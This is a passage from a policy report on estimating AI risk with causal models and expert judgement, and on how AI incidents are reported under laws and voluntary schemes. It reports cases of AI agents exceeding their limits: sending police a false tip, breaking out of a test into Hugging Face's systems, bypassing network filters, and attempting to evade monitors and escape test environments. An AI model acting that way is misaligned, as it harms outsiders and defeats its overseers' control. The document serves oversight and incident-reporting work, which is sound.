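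Real incidents can supply some of the same information if investigators record which controls were still intact at the end. In Norway, a group of pilots, technicians and safety staff reviews the most serious helicopter incidents and decides how many barriers remained between each one and a fatal accident. From 2006 to 2025, the group found 58 incidents with one barrier left and 11 with none, so about one in six of the 69 incidents that reached the last barrier also got past it. The group doesn't assign weights, and an AI sector could start sorting its incidents this way without them.

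The final step, in which an agent that nobody can stop causes a catastrophe, is the hardest to measure because no developer can safely stage it. Losses from human cyberattacks and large computer outages offer some guidance on how far damage spreads. Beyond that, analysts have to rely on causal models and expert judgement.

The weights would also go out of date quickly. When Havtil revised its weights in 2020, it could apply them to the previous 20 years because the platforms had changed little and it now understood them better. But a new AI model may be able to do more damage than its predecessor after the same unauthorised action, so a developer would have to repeat the tests for each major release and keep the old weights for incidents that involved the old models.

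## Estimating risk with causal models and expert judgement

When an accident is too rare to count, analysts can estimate its frequency from the smaller failures that would have to happen first. They arrange these failures in a fault tree or an event tree, enter measured frequencies where they have them, and ask experts to estimate the rest. Britain's railways have had such a model since 2001. Researchers have made a few early attempts for frontier AI, but most of the numbers came from expert opinion, and one project used an AI model in place of the experts.

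### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, the analyst adds their frequencies. If several things must go wrong together, the analyst multiplies the frequency of one by the probability of each of the others. An event tree starts from the same event and works forwards, splitting wherever the outcome could differ, until each branch ends in a number of casualties. The two trees, joined at the event they share, are called a bowtie.

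Take an invented railway line where the shared event is a train running past a red signal and reaching a junction. Drivers miss a red signal ten times a year, and in 1 case in 100 the automatic brake fails to stop the train before the junction. Trains also slide past a red signal on leaf-covered rails twice a year. The automatic brake can't help then, because the driver is already braking, and 1 slide in 5 reaches the junction. The fault tree gives:

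(10 × 0.01) + (2 × 0.2) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 a year

For the event tree, suppose that another train is in the way 1 time in 50, and that a fifth of the resulting collisions happen at high speed:

| Outcome | Frequency a year | Deaths each time | Deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No other train in the way | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-speed collision | 0.008 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| High-speed collision | 0.002 | 10 | 0.020 |
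| Total | 0.5 | | 0.024 |

The line averages one collision a century and has a 37% chance of going a hundred years without one. But its operator can measure most of the inputs within a few years by counting missed signals and slides, testing the brake and checking the timetable. Only the number of deaths per collision has to come from other railways or engineering calculations. The tree also helps the operator decide what to fix. Slides make up one in six of the signals passed at red but 80% of the risk, so clearing leaves would prevent more deaths than retraining drivers.

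The accuracy of the estimate depends on the tree. Each probability has to take account of the failures before it, because a slippery day that makes one train slide may make the other slide too. Any cause that nobody thought of is left out of the tree, which amounts to giving it a frequency of zero. Errors also multiply along a branch. If each of four factors could be too high or too low by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the comparable margin for the product is a factor of about nine.

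### Britain's Safety Risk Model

RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, maintains the Safety Risk Model for the national network. Global Railway Review's *Measuring and modelling safety risk on GB's mainline railways* (2010) describes a version with 120 hazardous events, ranging from falls on station platforms to train collisions, and more than 2,000 precursors to them. For each event, the model multiplies its frequency by its average consequence. RSSB takes the frequencies of common events directly from the industry's database, which then held over 1.7 million records. It uses fault and event trees for rare events, and expert judgement to fill gaps in both the data and the trees.

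The results are in "fatalities and weighted injuries" a year. One death counts the same as 10 major injuries, 200 reportable minor injuries or 1,000 non-reportable ones. The version published in June 2009 put the national total at 141.3 a year, excluding suicides. Deaths accounted for 67 of that, major injuries for about 50, and minor injuries and shock for the rest.

A common unit lets the industry compare frequent minor accidents with rare disasters, which a risk matrix does badly. Slips, trips and falls came to 25.4 of these units a year, or 47% of all the risk to passengers. The government also used the model to set a target of reducing passenger and workforce risk by 3% between April 2009 and March 2014. It measured progress with the model because a few years of accident counts are weak evidence about rare disasters.

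The Precursor Indicator Model makes the Safety Risk Model's results more useful from day to day. It tracks over 50 possible causes of a collision or derailment, using the past year's near misses, faults and errors. According to its *Safety Risk Analysis*, RSSB calibrates the indicator with the Safety Risk Model's estimates, much as Norway's indicator takes its weights from risk analyses of individual platforms. Because one stormy year could distort the trend, RSSB also publishes a longer moving average for the causes that depend most on weather.

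The Risk Profile Tool adapts the national results to one operator by combining the national model with details of the operator's services and the events it has recorded. In the simplest case, an operator with 4% of the country's passengers would start with 4% of the 25.4 for slips, trips and falls, or about 1.0 a year, and adjust that figure if its own stations have more or fewer falls. The operator can also leave out events that don't apply to it and compare its profile with the national one.

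Keeping such tools up to date with the underlying model takes work. The Risk Profile Tool still runs on version 8.5 of the model, although version 9 is available, and RSSB plans to realign the two when it releases version 10.

### What the rail regulator's review found

The rail regulator commissioned *Review of LU and RSSB Safety Risk Models* (Taig and Hunt, 2012) to find out whether it could base its priorities on the Safety Risk Model and a similar model at London Underground. The two consultants had helped update parts of both models, so they knew them well but were partly reviewing their own work. They concluded that the regulator "can and should rely on these models", because nothing else gave a better picture of current risk.

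A causal model can be used to identify a possible disaster before it happens. After the King's Cross fire, London Underground's board wanted to know whether it had overlooked other possible accidents on that scale. With a causal model, London Underground identified flooding as one, and it used the results to guide the investment that reduced the risk.

Taig and Hunt also compared both models with five years of passenger deaths:

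| Deaths a year | National railway | London Underground |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| Predicted, excluding train accidents | About 8 | About 3.9 |
| Actual (none in train accidents) | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Luck could explain the national gap, because if deaths outside train accidents truly averaged 8 a year, about one five-year period in five would have 34 or fewer. But if the Underground's deaths had averaged 3.9 a year, the chance of four or fewer in five years would have been only about 1 in 40,000, so its model was almost certainly too pessimistic.

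Taig and Hunt suspected that the Underground had kept some estimates too long and relied on too much old data. They didn't consider a four- or fivefold error a major reason to distrust the model. That seems lenient, because the Underground updated its estimates for only a few events a year, so the errors were uneven, and an outdated row can distort the ranking even if the total is roughly right. When the Underground reviewed derailments and collisions in 2008, those estimates fell about tenfold. It hadn't reviewed its estimate for train fires, which then looked too large by comparison.

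Train accidents are the reason for using fault and event trees, but five years of data on deaths could hardly test the predictions for them. The national model predicted about 2.4 deaths a year from train accidents, or 12 in five years, and there were none. But if such accidents killed ten people each on average, 12 deaths would mean only 1.2 expected accidents, and the chance of having none would be 30%.

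Neither model showed how uncertain its estimates were, though RSSB was working on this. The consultants also warned the regulator not to rank risks by size alone. A large risk that inspectors can't influence may deserve less of their time than a smaller one that depends on how well operators deal with leaves on the line.

### What an average hides

An average, even an accurate one, doesn't distinguish a steady loss from a rare disaster. Suppose one risk kills one person every year and another kills 500 people once every 500 years. The register would list both as 1.0 deaths a year. But a single disaster can overwhelm hospitals or close an industry, and nobody can check the estimate for the rarer risk against experience.

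The rail models can deal with this by reporting how often an accident would kill more than a given number of people. The steady risk has no chance of killing 100 people at once, while the rare one has a 1 in 500 chance each year. A register for risks with heavy-tailed losses needs a column for that probability as well as one for the average. The column shows readers how much depends on the rare branch, although it doesn't make that branch any easier to estimate.

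### Asking experts in a structured way

Analysts ask experts for estimates when neither records nor tests provide them. In an ordinary workshop, people who speak early or hold senior posts can sway the rest. Structured elicitation reduces this influence by collecting separate estimates before anyone talks. The Delphi method then shows everyone the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and asks for new estimates, usually over several rounds.

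*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first make private estimates, then discuss them to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically. The paper cites research showing that the discussion makes answers more accurate.

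A plain average of experts' estimates gives the best and worst experts equal influence. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method instead weights experts by their performance on calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value and a 5% chance of being above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

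If *s* is the share of true answers that fell in each of these four bands and *p* is the share that should have, the analyst measures the mismatch as:

*D* = the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bands

If an expert is well calibrated, 2*nD* for *n* questions roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. Suppose Expert A's bands contain 4, 6, 6 and 4 answers, and Expert B's contain 2, 8, 9 and 1. A scores about 0.006 and B about 0.83. The analyst then multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges were. Even if A's ranges were twice as informative as B's, A would get about 1% of the weight. Cooke's method often drops such an expert.

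*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. As expected, performance weights did better in 32 of them on the questions used to set the weights. When the researchers held back some questions for testing, performance weights still did better in 26, on a score that combines calibration with the narrowness of the ranges. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights gave somewhat better calibration. Cooke was testing his own method, but 26 out of 33 would be very unlikely if the weights made no difference.

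Good calibration questions resemble the question that experts will finally be asked. Before asking pilots about fatal birdstrikes, a regulator could ask them how many strikes various aerodromes recorded last year. There are no past AI catastrophes to ask about. An organiser could ask experts to predict benchmark scores or the number of unauthorised agent actions next quarter, but experts who predict these well may be no better at judging how a catastrophe would unfold.

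Experts' estimates of very small probabilities are hard to score, because a short record without events barely distinguishes an estimate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000. Testing experts on the steps towards a catastrophe would be more practical. For example, a developer could ask experts to predict how many staged attacks will get past its monitoring, then run the test.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

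*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest such exercise on AI risk, compared 24 risks in three rounds of surveys between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. In later rounds they saw histograms of the group's answers and the reasons behind them.

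The panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity. Its second column of figures assumes pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

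| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | At least 5% |

The survey relied only on expert judgement, with no causal model or measured frequencies, and it didn't weight experts by performance. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far such experts might be wrong as a group. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than AI experts in general, partly because some participants nominated themselves. They also cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes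 than superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) did.

Other forecasts provide only a loose check. Forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues' definition also counts a $100 billion loss and a million deaths equally, so two experts who gave the same probability may have had different events in mind.

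The 24 risks would not work well as separate entries in a register. "Competitive dynamics" and "dangerous capabilities" are conditions that could contribute to many accidents, like some of the themes in New Zealand's helicopter profile. The risks also overlap, since an AI-assisted bioweapon could belong under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their estimates as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated and nobody asked the panel for a combined figure. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

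The study is more useful for filling in the risk owner column. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. A convenor would still have to assign each action to a specific developer or agency, because organisations that share responsibility can easily leave the action to each other.

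### Putting numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to build something closer to the rail model. Its pilot covered the step of an attack on a large company in which criminals create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. In a two-hour workshop, cybersecurity experts estimated how much this chance would rise if the criminals had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours on the chosen tasks.

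The experts had 15 minutes for each of the five tasks, including discussion. Their answers implied a success rate of 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025 and 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Murray and colleagues had complete answers from seven people and excluded two experts who had misread the question. Linking the measured benchmark results to real malware relied entirely on judgement.

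In December 2025, SaferAI published nine full models, in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each estimates the yearly damage in dollars as:

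attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The model calculates the probability of success by multiplying the chances of each step in an attack, such as breaking in, gaining wider access, and stealing or encrypting data, given that the previous step succeeded. The four main factors are also multiplied together, so if AI raised each by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high. The computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a spread of results instead of a single figure.

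The inputs came from very different sources:

| Input | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| What AI models can do | Measured on Cybench and BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities |
| Attacks and damage without AI | Incident reports, industry data and case studies, with expert judgement in the gaps |
| Effect of AI on ransomware attacks against smaller firms | Judged by nine cybersecurity experts over two rounds |
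| Effect of AI in the other eight scenarios | Generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 under five invented expert profiles, then checked by one human expert |

Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates per round for the ransomware scenario alone, so Murray and colleagues tried AI-generated estimates for the other scenarios. They could compare the two methods only on the ransomware scenario. The AI-generated probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but the AI-generated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the AI-generated one.

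With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the rare large values and lowered the average. The apparent fall in risk is therefore partly an artefact of how Claude expressed uncertainty.

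The human estimates also had faults. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues weighted all experts equally, but they checked whether those whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they recognised they might be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

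The models leave out improvements in defence, assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, and can't account for entirely new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues add that experts find it hard to allow for extreme losses when they estimate an average, and suggest modelling those losses separately. All nine scenarios involve people misusing AI, so the models would need new trees for the unauthorised agent actions that developers recorded in 2026.

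### Hazard analysis without probabilities

An analyst can look for missing causes before estimating any of them. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats accidents as failures to keep a system within safe limits. Engineers have used it in aviation, rail and car manufacturing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that AI developers need something like it, because their safety frameworks mention workshops and internal discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards.

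The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Describe what could cause each unsafe action.

In the third stage, the analyst considers whether harm could follow if someone fails to take an action, takes it wrongly, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough. A bird patrol at an airstrip, for example, might not go out, might drive birds into an aircraft's path, might arrive after the landing, or might leave before the birds have settled elsewhere. An AI developer can examine a decision to shut down a system in the same way. Staff might have the authority and equipment to shut it down but act too late because a warning reached the wrong team.

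A fault tree that includes only broken parts could easily omit this last problem, since everything worked as designed. Mylius reports that two Google engineers applied STPA part-time for five months and found defects, and that fixing these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google made this assessment itself, with hindsight, and it concerned the reliability of an online service. To test the method on frontier AI, researchers could give the same system to two teams, one with STPA and one without, and compare the hazards they find.

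System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires an accurate account of how the system works, but not data on how often incidents occur. Analysts use their judgement to identify hazards and causes, and often produce a long list that doesn't show which items matter most. STPA could therefore help a convenor decide which rows a register should have, but other methods would be needed to rate them. Twelve developers will each have a different control diagram, but will probably share some actions, such as withdrawing an agent's access or warning another company.

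### False precision or a way to find mistakes

Critics object that numbers like these give false precision. A figure such as 21.5% looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it but forget that it was estimated without any past cases. Multiplying several guesses can also make the result look more scientific than the guesses themselves. Murray and colleagues partly agree. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider them better suited to comparing risks.

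They defend publishing the figures because specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may find that one expects ten attacks a year and the other a thousand. Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork, because a developer that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable even if it never wrote down an estimate.

The London Underground model is good evidence for this defence. In 2010, analysts predicted 1.88 passenger deaths a year at platforms and between platforms and trains, although there had been none for over three years. After two more years without a death, the prediction was clearly too high. If the analysts had called the risk "medium", nobody could have shown that they were wrong.

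But publishing an estimate makes it easier to correct only if someone can collect the evidence. The Underground could correct its figure because the predicted deaths were frequent enough that their absence was evidence of an error. An estimated probability of AI catastrophe can't be checked this way for many years. The Delphi study's forecasts run to 2030, so their outcomes will be known too late to help a developer choosing its controls now.

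One reason to prefer SaferAI's approach over a single overall probability, even though its present results are weak, is that researchers can replace some of its guesses with measurements. For instance, they can compare how often people complete a step of a simulated attack with and without AI. They can't measure every input, since nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best hackers. A register that uses such a model should give ranges, mark each input as measured or judged, and record when someone last checked it. When a developer tests its monitoring, it can replace the relevant guess and recalculate the results that depend on it.

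## What AI developers report, and to whom

Developers have recorded many incidents in which their AI agents did things nobody had asked for, but other developers hear about few of them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union mainly cover incidents that have already caused serious harm. If developers disclose precursors to such harm at all, they mostly do so voluntarily.

### How an incident gets lost

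In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic didn't notice for 72 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga. Hoefer (2026) adds in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic told the police in early October and that the police criticised the delay.

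Before other developers can learn from one company's incident, someone has to notice it and the company has to decide that it matters. The company must then tell whoever was affected and report to an authority or industry body, which has to pass on the lesson. If any of these steps fails, other developers may not learn from the incident.

Developers sometimes detect incidents quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*, when an OpenAI agent bypassed its network filters on 20 September, the company's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes. In other cases, outsiders found the incident first. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that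 it had not disclosed the episode.

Developers can also take months to notify the victim of an incident. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, which delivers the country's health and welfare payments, that AI agents had breached one of its websites.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, adds deadlines. The table is based on the version of SB 53 signed in September 2025, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor and legislature agreed on that December, and the code that the European Commission published in July 2025.

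| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What others learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if danger is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
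| RAISE Act | Large developers | Safety incidents, on lines close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | That office's yearly reports |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine sharing |

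The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it didn't apply to any of the incidents of 2026.

The false tip to the police probably falls outside SB 53 because it caused no reported injuries. In a much more serious event in July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. California officials said this breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting either, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI.

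SB 53's wording helps explain the officials' answer. Without a death, an injury or a catastrophe, only the clause on deception could apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length over whether either condition was met.

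OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, which seems to fit the code's category of cybersecurity breaches because that category doesn't depend on injury. But GovAI points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The AI Office could therefore know about a weakness without other developers learning that they have it too.

The deadlines are also less strict than they look, because they start only when the developer knows about the incident. If a developer takes 72 days to notice an incident and then uses the full 72 hours that New York allows, the state receives the report 75 days after the incident happened. Cutting the deadline to an hour would bring the report forward by about three days, far less than the 36 days gained by noticing the incident in half the time.

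GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source. Easier tracing would have helped the wiki's owners, who could not easily have known whose agents were posting.

### Four voluntary channels

Several voluntary arrangements could cover the incidents that the laws leave out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has run an information exchange among its members since March 2025, which it describes in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). In September, OpenAI published a framework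 for its own disclosures, and in October, three US agencies published recommended practices.

| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | What others learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Information on vulnerabilities, threats or dangerous capabilities | Ongoing | Other members | Members get the details; the public gets general updates |
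| SAFE (proposed) | Participating organisations | AI security incidents and near misses | 72 hours to notify customers; 90 days for an update on repairs | SAFE and the organisations affected | Recommendations, tests and detection rules |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Unintended behaviour that its senior safety staff select | Sometimes before it has finished investigating | The public | Accounts of selected incidents |
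| US agencies' practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | Public details as early as feasible | Centres at two agencies | Public details where appropriate |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange safety and security information. The six members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, half of the twelve companies with published safety frameworks. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't say how many items members shared or whether all six contributed. It plans to try the exchange with developers outside the Forum.

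The agreement suits jailbreaks better than runaway agents. Members can discuss "model autonomy" as a capability, but the agreement has no separate category for incidents. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed safety purposes, such as testing models and improving monitoring. Compiling a sector-wide register is not one of them, so members would probably have to amend the agreement before a convenor could use their information in one.

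The Forum and GovAI disagree about near misses. The Forum prefers to leave them to voluntary channels. It argues that broad reporting duties would make serious incidents harder to find among trivial ones, and that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report. It published this view in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Its members would have to comply with any wider duty.

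A measurable threshold would address much of the Forum's reasonable worry about the volume of reports. Norway's offshore survey counts only gas leaks above 0.1 kg per second, which excludes trivial leaks but includes larger ones that never ignite. A regulator could require a separate report whenever an AI agent takes an unauthorised action on a system outside the company, and quarterly totals for everything else. The false tip would require a separate report, while a failed attempt to leave a test environment would be counted in the quarterly totals.

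SAFE would cover near misses from the start. It would take confidential reports, look for controls that keep failing and publish ways to fix them. The alliance behind it has more than 100 member organisations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The named drafters are Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, but only NVIDIA is among the twelve companies with frameworks. SAFE will need the other eleven to take part, since they have most of the relevant incidents.

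One of SAFE's draft rules reads, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable" (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). A developer would have to report an agent's attack on a real company even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, since the target's systems are compromised either way.

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot who once reported a problem to NASA's system explains what made it trustworthy. NASA could not punish anyone, had no commercial interest in the outcome, and protected the pilot's identity. The aviation regulator had also agreed to limited immunity for pilots who promptly reported unintentional violations.

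SAFE could offer similar confidentiality, but only governments could grant the immunity. SAFE also seems to expect reports from organisations, whereas a pilot can write to NASA without asking an airline. An engineer whose managers had dismissed a near miss would therefore need another way to report it.

Under OpenAI's framework, researchers report misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from human intentions, to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI disclosed six incidents when it launched the framework and plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. For now, a fall in disclosures could mean either that the models are showing less misalignment or that senior staff have become more selective.

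Even the dates of the six incidents are unclear from the press accounts. The Indian Express dates one to October 2025, while *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) places all six in the previous six months. A common form would prevent this confusion if it had separate boxes for when an incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the victim.

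### The US government's steps since October

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website instead of a practice copy. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up on 4 October, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

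The task force called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an account by the news agency Anadolu. That account mentions no penalty and no way of checking compliance. On 17 October, task force head Jay Clayton was still citing the visa applications to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A developer would therefore be right to treat the demand as serious political pressure, but it is hard to see what legal rule it would break by reporting late.

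On 16 October, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For a sector register, the most useful part is a pair of definitions, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out:

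- An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set on the task, or the operator's means of human oversight.
- An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

Neither definition requires injury or loss. The agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised payments, so the false tip to the police would probably count if the operator had not allowed such messages. The Hugging Face breach would clearly count.

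The agencies do not count an action as "uninstructed" if the agent was following a hidden instruction. For example, if an agent emails a customer's files to a stranger because a web page contained a hidden instruction to do so, they do not treat it as primarily a control incident. They would if the agent had sent the files on its own initiative.

This distinction makes sense for research into causes, because a developer would fix the two problems differently. It is less helpful for a register, because a limit on outgoing email would stop both leaks, and investigators may not know the cause for weeks. The TechRadar piece also objects to leaving such cases out. A register could include both kinds of case and record the cause in a separate column.

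The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes practices under which organisations should meet any existing legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Developers should also preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation requires, since an investigator without them might have only the developer's own account.

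It isn't clear that the NIST centre could do much with a large number of reports. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials also said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which would make the centre a less neutral recipient than NASA.

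The task force met again on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that members heard about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, but does not describe the standards. Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A law that protects some sharing of cyber-threat information was due to expire in December. The task force's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

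Developers have similar legal fears. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. GovAI suggests trial "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early reporting. As in aviation, the protection should be limited. A company that promptly reports an honest mistake could avoid a penalty for it, but should still have to repair the damage and tell the victim.

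### What "tens of thousands of incidents" means

The largest published count of AI incidents comes from unnamed sources. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article published on 26 September by the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps included attempts to get past safeguards, escape test environments and avoid monitors.

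The total includes tests and real-world events, and both successful and unsuccessful attempts. In some tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total therefore mixes precursors with test results, some of which show only that a control worked.

Other outlets changed the description slightly. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) described incidents in which models "bypassed monitors and guardrails", omitting the failed attempts. It also attributed the behaviour to internal safety testing, omitting the real-world cases. A reader of that version would think the models had succeeded more often than they did, but only in tests.

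Here is how the report compares with the other available counts:

| Source | Number | What it includes | Activity behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mills | Tens of thousands | Problematic steps in tests and the real world, including failed attempts | Hundreds of thousands of test runs or more; real-world use unknown |
| TechRadar | About 30 | Unauthorised actions in training or tests that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed from July to October | Unknown |
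| TechRadar | Probably over 80 | The writer's own tally of company reports and other documented cases | Unknown |
| California's suit | At least 80 | Alleged cases involving OpenAI's agents | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | 10 | Test runs with unauthorised real-world activity | 122 runs |

The figures are compatible even though the largest is hundreds of times the smaller ones, because TechRadar's writer counted publicly documented cases, while Mills's sources included cases that the companies had not yet made public, many of them minor. Nobody can work out from these figures what share of serious incidents developers have disclosed.

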